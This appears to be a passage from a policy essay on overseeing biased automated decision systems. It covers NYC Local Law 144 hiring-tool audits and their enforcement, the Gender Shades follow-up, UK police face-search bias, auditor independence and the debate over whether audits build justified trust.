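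In the Commission's summary, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The fair AI reduced gender bias, but participants' existing biases still influenced their decisions.

*BiasLab* (2026) reports a stronger effect in another experiment. People who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose its favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, while people without AI help chose candidates of different races at equal rates.

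Reviewers do catch some errors. A Parliament Magazine commentary by researchers cites UK child-welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. But in the researchers' own experiment, people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

Errors and disparities need different kinds of review. A child-welfare worker may know something about a family that makes the model's advice obviously wrong. But a loan officer sees only one version of each file, so a biased refusal can look reasonable. If the model wrongly refuses one Black applicant in 20, an officer could read dozens of files without seeing a pattern.

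Reviewers can also widen a gap. Suppose officers reverse 12% of the model's refusals of white applicants but only 6% of its refusals of Black applicants. At Larkfield's usual approval rates, the final approval rates would be 64.8% and 48.3%, so the gap would grow from 15 points to 16.5. The auditor should compare how often officers overrule the model for each group and check whether the files justify the difference.

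Larkfield can plant wrong recommendations, as in the earlier check on reviewers of explanations, and count how many the officers correct for each group of applicants. For a random share of real files, officers could record their own decision before seeing the model's recommendation. Comparing that decision with their final one would show how much the recommendation sways them, and whether it does so more for some applicants than for others.

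## What makes oversight last

Larkfield could run every test described so far, find a serious gap between groups and tell nobody. Testing therefore supports oversight only if it produces evidence that outsiders can check and owners publicly correct the failures in their systems. The record of those corrections must then give the public a reason to keep trusting oversight, and legislators a reason to keep the law that supports it.

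Trust without any of this isn't justified, for example when people trust a system because it has a certificate they have never read. Justified trust rises when a system deserves it and falls when it doesn't, so people need a way to learn about the system's problems. New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-documented attempt to create one by statute.

### What New York's audits must contain

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The audit must report selection rates (or, for tools that give scores, the above-median shares described earlier) and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer must post a summary on its website and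 notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

The law leaves out other protected characteristics. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that when advocates asked why it didn't cover disability, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure (National Academies, *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management*, 2025).

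The city's rules also limit the law to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same résumé scorer. One gives the score 40% of the weight, with 30% each for an interview and a writing test. The other weights all three equally. Only the first employer needs an audit, even if both reject the same people.

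Publishing the counts lets outsiders check the arithmetic, which is useful because even the worked example of an audit in the city's own rules contains a mistake. The table by race lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204. The table by race and sex lists 395, of whom it selected 172, and only these figures agree with the totals for men and women. With these figures, the impact ratio for Hispanic applicants would be 0.84 instead of the 0.97 in the example.

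Only one ratio in that example is below 0.80. It is 0.79, for Native American women, and is based on 17 applicants. The rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so an auditor could leave this one out. The exception has a good statistical reason, because selecting one more of the 17 women would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor must still publish the group's size and selection rate, so a careful reader could calculate the missing ratio.

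### How few employers published an audit

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for jobs. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers that were hiring in the city at the time accounted for 14 of the audit reports and 12 of the notices.

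The 95% of employers with no audit on their websites didn't necessarily break the law. They might not use such a tool, or might have decided that their tool didn't dominate the decision. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

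Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.80. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that, in their experience, many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below 0.80 for some group. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The researchers also knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.80 for two groups, though they couldn't establish why.

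Selective publication can make a market look much fairer than it is. Suppose 200 employers commission audits and half of them get at least one ratio below 0.80. If 40 of the 100 employers with good results publish them, but only 4 of the other 100 do, about 9% of the published audits will show a problem, compared with 50% of all the audits.

An employer's lawyer could reasonably advise against publishing an audit, because the city's fine for a missing audit is at most $1,500 a day, while a published ratio of 0.65 could become evidence in a discrimination suit. The law sets no minimum ratio, and according to city guidance reported in Ogletree Deakins' *New York City Releases New Guidance*, it doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result. The law therefore gives outsiders some evidence they can check, but any pressure to correct bad results has to come from other laws or from embarrassment.

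### Seventeen possible violations where the city found one

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

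The department examined 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential violations, though some companies may have had more than one. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

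All 32 companies were on the list because they had published an audit, so they were probably among the more compliant employers in the city. The comparison doesn't cover employers that published no audit. DLA Piper adds that the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help deciding what counted as a violation.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints, and few came. In testimony on another bill, it treated the small number as compatible with an "education-first" approach. But when the Comptroller's staff tried calling the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

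Even a working phone line wouldn't have brought in many complaints. An applicant who sees no notice can't know that a tool was involved. The grounds for complaint are also narrow. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page says people can report a missing audit, summary or notice, but it doesn't list discrimination by a tool that has all three.

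Sources disagree about whether the department could have done more. *Null Compliance* says the department lacks the power to investigate proactively, whereas Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the law allows proactive enforcement, which the department rarely used. The statute doesn't require a complaint before the city acts, which supports the Comptroller's view, but it gives the department no special right to inspect an employer's software.

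#### What has changed since

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to investigate every potential violation the Comptroller had identified, though it might look at some. The department cited limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it could hardly have tested for that by relying on complaints.

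A lack of resources is now less of an excuse for the department. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that it has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and plans to add 71 positions to its existing 450. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the department and two other city agencies warned that relying on an algorithm is no defence for breaking the law. The department's largest recent case, a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash in September, concerned delivery workers' pay. The settlement shows that the city can make a company pay a large sum, but not that it has started to do so over hiring tools.

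The Comptroller's reviews of city agencies' own use of AI suggest that progress may be slow. A 2023 audit found the agencies' oversight incomplete and ad hoc. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the audit's recommendations and still had no complete inventory of its AI tools or formal process for public concerns. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which is supposed to take public complaints, was due by June. In August City Hall described the office as moving ahead, with six positions in the budget.

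### Gender Shades and its follow-up

An older case went better, though no law required the testing. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guessed whether a face was male or female. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labeled each face by skin tone, and ran them through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Each product misclassified no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but about 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women.

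Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*. They added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't named.

| Product | Errors on darker-skinned women, first test | Errors, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
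| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first study had released better versions. The two companies it hadn't named still had error rates like those the named companies had started with, which is some evidence that public naming caused the improvement, rather than progress across the whole industry. The comparison can't settle the matter because it covers only five companies, which weren't assigned at random. The follow-up also used the same set of faces, so a company could have improved more on parliamentarians' portraits than on ordinary photographs.

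Several features of the test made the companies likely to fix their products. The researchers could test the products without the companies' permission, and they named the companies when they published the failures. Anyone could understand the measure, because labeling a woman as a man is wrong under any theory of fairness. Fixing the products was also a small burden compared with the embarrassment. Larkfield's approval gap would be harder to present this way, because people would argue about whether it was an error and outsiders can't freely submit loan applications to Larkfield's model.

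### Who knew about the police face searches

British police can use software to compare a suspect's photograph with millions of custody photographs in the Police National Database. In December 2025 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, published tests of this software run by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. The tests measured how often the software suggested a match for someone who wasn't in the database. At one setting this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

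The average for Black people hid a further gap: 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. Testing by race alone would have understated the problem for Black women and greatly overstated it for Black men.

The Guardian and Liberty Investigates, a journalism unit, reported from internal documents that police leaders had known about the software's bias since September 2024. Police leaders ordered forces to raise the similarity score needed for a match, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The leaders reversed the order within about a month.

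The laboratory had found the bias, and the police had corrected for it and then reversed the correction, more than a year before the public heard about any of this. The UK's data protection regulator complained that nobody had told it about the bias, even though it was in regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

The police had to weigh lost leads against false matches. Some of the lost matches would have been useful, but the number is unclear because the fall from 56% to 14% includes false matches as well. The Home Office also pointed out that trained staff check each suggested match, and it had bought a replacement algorithm that showed no significant bias in independent tests. But the police, who wanted the leads, made the tradeoff themselves. People who might be falsely matched had no say, and no regulator knew about the issue.

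### Comparing the arrangements

| | New York hiring tools | Gender Shades | UK police searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the tester | Employer or vendor | The researchers themselves | Home Office |
| When outsiders saw bad results | Only if the employer posted them | On publication | Over a year after police leaders knew |
| Penalty for a bad result | None under this law | Bad publicity | None that took effect automatically |
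| What followed | Unknown | Better versions within about a year | A correction, then a reversal |

#### Who selects and pays the auditor

New York's rules disqualify an auditor that helped to build, sell or use the tool, or that is employed by or has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer can still choose and pay the auditor. An auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to pick the more lenient of two defensible methods, which can affect the results even if nobody lies.

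The best evidence on this comes from an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Factories there normally hired the auditors who measured their emissions. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and sent a second team to recheck some of their readings. Later they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors reported far fewer false passes, and the factories they audited cut emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

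A regulator could copy most of this for hiring tools or loans. Lenders would pay into a fund, the regulator would assign the auditor, and a second firm would repeat part of each test. Measuring an auditor's accuracy would be harder, because a second team can't directly measure the right answer in a lending model. Planted disparities would help, since the regulator would know their size.

#### Access for auditors and researchers

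An independent auditor may still have little access to the tool it is auditing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that New York's rules leave auditors to work out how to get access and what evidence to collect. The employer often can't help, because it rents the tool from a vendor that keeps the model and the training data. *Null Compliance* traces this problem to the city's limited jurisdiction, which covers local employers but not software companies based elsewhere.

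Outside researchers are in a weaker position unless a product is open to the public, as the face-analysis products were. The pymetrics study depended on a data agreement that gave the company no veto. At the National Academies' workshop, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called for legal safe harbours for outsiders who test commercial systems. These would protect researchers from being sued for sending test applications, but they wouldn't require vendors to hand over records.

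#### Publishing failures

New York has no central register of audits, so employers can post a summary wherever they like on their sites. The Cornell students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average, often without finding anything. A register would fix that, and it would do more good if auditors had to enter each audit when they start it, before anyone knows the result, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. The city could then see which reports were missing and ask for them.

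Employers would object that they were being forced to publish evidence against themselves. A city could respond by protecting them from some liability while they fix a problem they have disclosed, though it cannot waive federal or state law. This protection should be limited, because if a published ratio of 0.65 could never be used in court, an employer might publish it every year and change nothing.

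#### Penalties

At $1,500 a day, an employer that used an unaudited tool all year would owe at most $547,500. If it thinks there is a 2% chance that the city will catch it and impose the full fine, the expected cost is about $11,000, which may be less than the price of an audit. Better enforcement could change this calculation without a higher fine. But the penalty is for missing paperwork, so even perfect enforcement wouldn't make an employer repair a biased tool. In Illinois, the discriminatory effect is itself the violation, as National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains.

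Besides imposing a fine, the DoorDash settlement requires the company to set up a system through which workers can send details of their trips directly to the department, whose analysts will look for further violations. This gives the department a continuing second source of data that the company doesn't control. A similar system for hiring might let rejected applicants send in their applications and rejection letters.

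#### Contesting a decision

New York's notice must explain how a candidate can request a different selection process. The city's rules specify that employers don't have to provide one, although DLA Piper calls this a right to opt out. The law also preserves people's existing rights to sue for discrimination, but these are of limited use to somebody who can't find out how the tool scored them. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has proposed a POWER Act that would let individuals and non-profits sue over unlawful business practices more generally.

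From 1 July 2027, a California employer that relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone must tell them so and name a human they can ask about the decision, according to National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use*.

A right to contest decisions also helps the auditor. If Larkfield reviews refusals on request and overturns 15% of those for Black applicants but 5% of those for white applicants, the auditor has found a likely disparity without designing a test for it. People who appeal may not be typical, so the auditor would still need to check the finding.

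### Do audits certify harmful systems?

Some critics would prefer fewer audits because they believe an audit makes a bad system respectable. An employer can post a table of ratios above 0.80 and call its tool independently audited, even if the auditor looked only at race and sex and never checked whether the tool can identify good workers. Ragnedda and Ruiu's "bias laundering" is a version of this objection. Testing can also improve a system that people would be better off without. For example, face-analysis software that works equally well on everyone is fairer, but also more useful to a government that wants to track its whole population.

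Defenders of testing reply that most of these systems would be in use anyway, and that without tests the people harmed by them would have no evidence. Test results also sometimes lead officials to abandon a system. Amsterdam ended its welfare-fraud pilot because officials could not claim that the model was fair after seeing the city's own measurements. If the city had followed the critics' advice and refused to measure, it would have had less reason to stop.

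Which side is right depends mostly on whether a bad result can have consequences. In Amsterdam, an official could cancel the project and did. Local Law 144 doesn't stop an employer from publishing a terrible audit and continuing to use the tool, so the critics have a good case there. The auditor can reduce the harm by stating on the first page which groups, decisions and versions the test covered, and by refusing to issue a seal or a pass. A deployer should also have to write down before the test what result would make it withdraw the system, because if it can't think of one, the audit is probably for show.

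### Can oversight survive disagreement about fairness?

The other objection is that people disagree deeply about what fairness requires, so a testing regime built on one side's definition may last only until the other side wins an election. Recent US history supports this. The EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI and discrimination in 2025, and the federal dispute over disparate impact has since put the four-fifths rule in doubt.

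Local Law 144 suggests part of what makes oversight last. New York City modelled its impact ratio on the federal guidelines that the EEOC is trying to withdraw, but it wrote the formula into its own rules and never adopted the guidelines' 0.80 threshold, known as the four-fifths rule. If the federal guidelines are withdrawn, the city's employers will still have to count how many people of each group their tools select. The law is a weak remedy without a threshold, but opponents of the four-fifths rule also have less to repeal.

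Oversight is more likely to last if its measurements don't depend on a contested judgement about what counts as discrimination. An auditor who publishes the number of applicants, selections and errors for each group lets readers apply whichever standard they prefer. Matched-case tests appeal to even more people, because those who reject disparate impact usually agree that changing the name on an application shouldn't change the decision. And hardly anyone would defend a police facial recognition system that returns a false match in 9.9% of searches for Black women who aren't in the database.

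Keeping the measurement of discrimination separate from the decision about what to allow probably makes oversight harder to abolish, but there are too few cases to be sure. People can still dispute the measurements, because someone has to choose the groups and the outcome before anything can be counted, and some people object to collecting data on race at all. A legislature or court also eventually has to impose a standard that settles what should happen to a tool with a ratio of 0.75, and whoever loses that argument may attack the measurements as well.

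### Does testing raise justified trust?

There is much less evidence for the last step, from correction to trust. Gender Shades and its follow-up measured error rates, but not whether people trusted the products more afterwards or whether that trust was justified. The UK case shows that concealment can damage a regulator's confidence, but not that disclosure would have increased it. In New York, the Cornell team concluded that researchers can't know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor, because nobody knows how many employers use these tools.

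Disclosure might even backfire. *Null Compliance* cites an experiment in which equal-opportunity statements reduced applications from minority job seekers, and another study in which such statements led minority applicants to reveal information that exposed them to more discrimination. A notice that a hiring tool has passed a bias audit could have similar effects, but apparently no one has tested this.

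An experiment could fairly easily test whether audit reports help people tell sound tools from biased ones. Researchers would show people several hiring tools, some sound and some known to be biased, and randomly vary whether each came with its audit report. Suppose 50% of people are willing to use either kind without a report. If the reports raise that to 70% for the sound tools and lower it to 30% for the biased ones, they have produced justified trust. If willingness rises to 70% for both, people are responding to the word "audited" rather than to the findings, and the reports have made them easier to mislead.

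Learning whether either kind of trust helps a law last would take longer. Researchers would have to follow places with and without mandatory testing for years and compare how often each group weakened its rules, while accounting for the possibility that places that adopt testing may already be more supportive of regulation. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees. The study could also supply the missing count of employers that use these tools, if the city asks employers about it.
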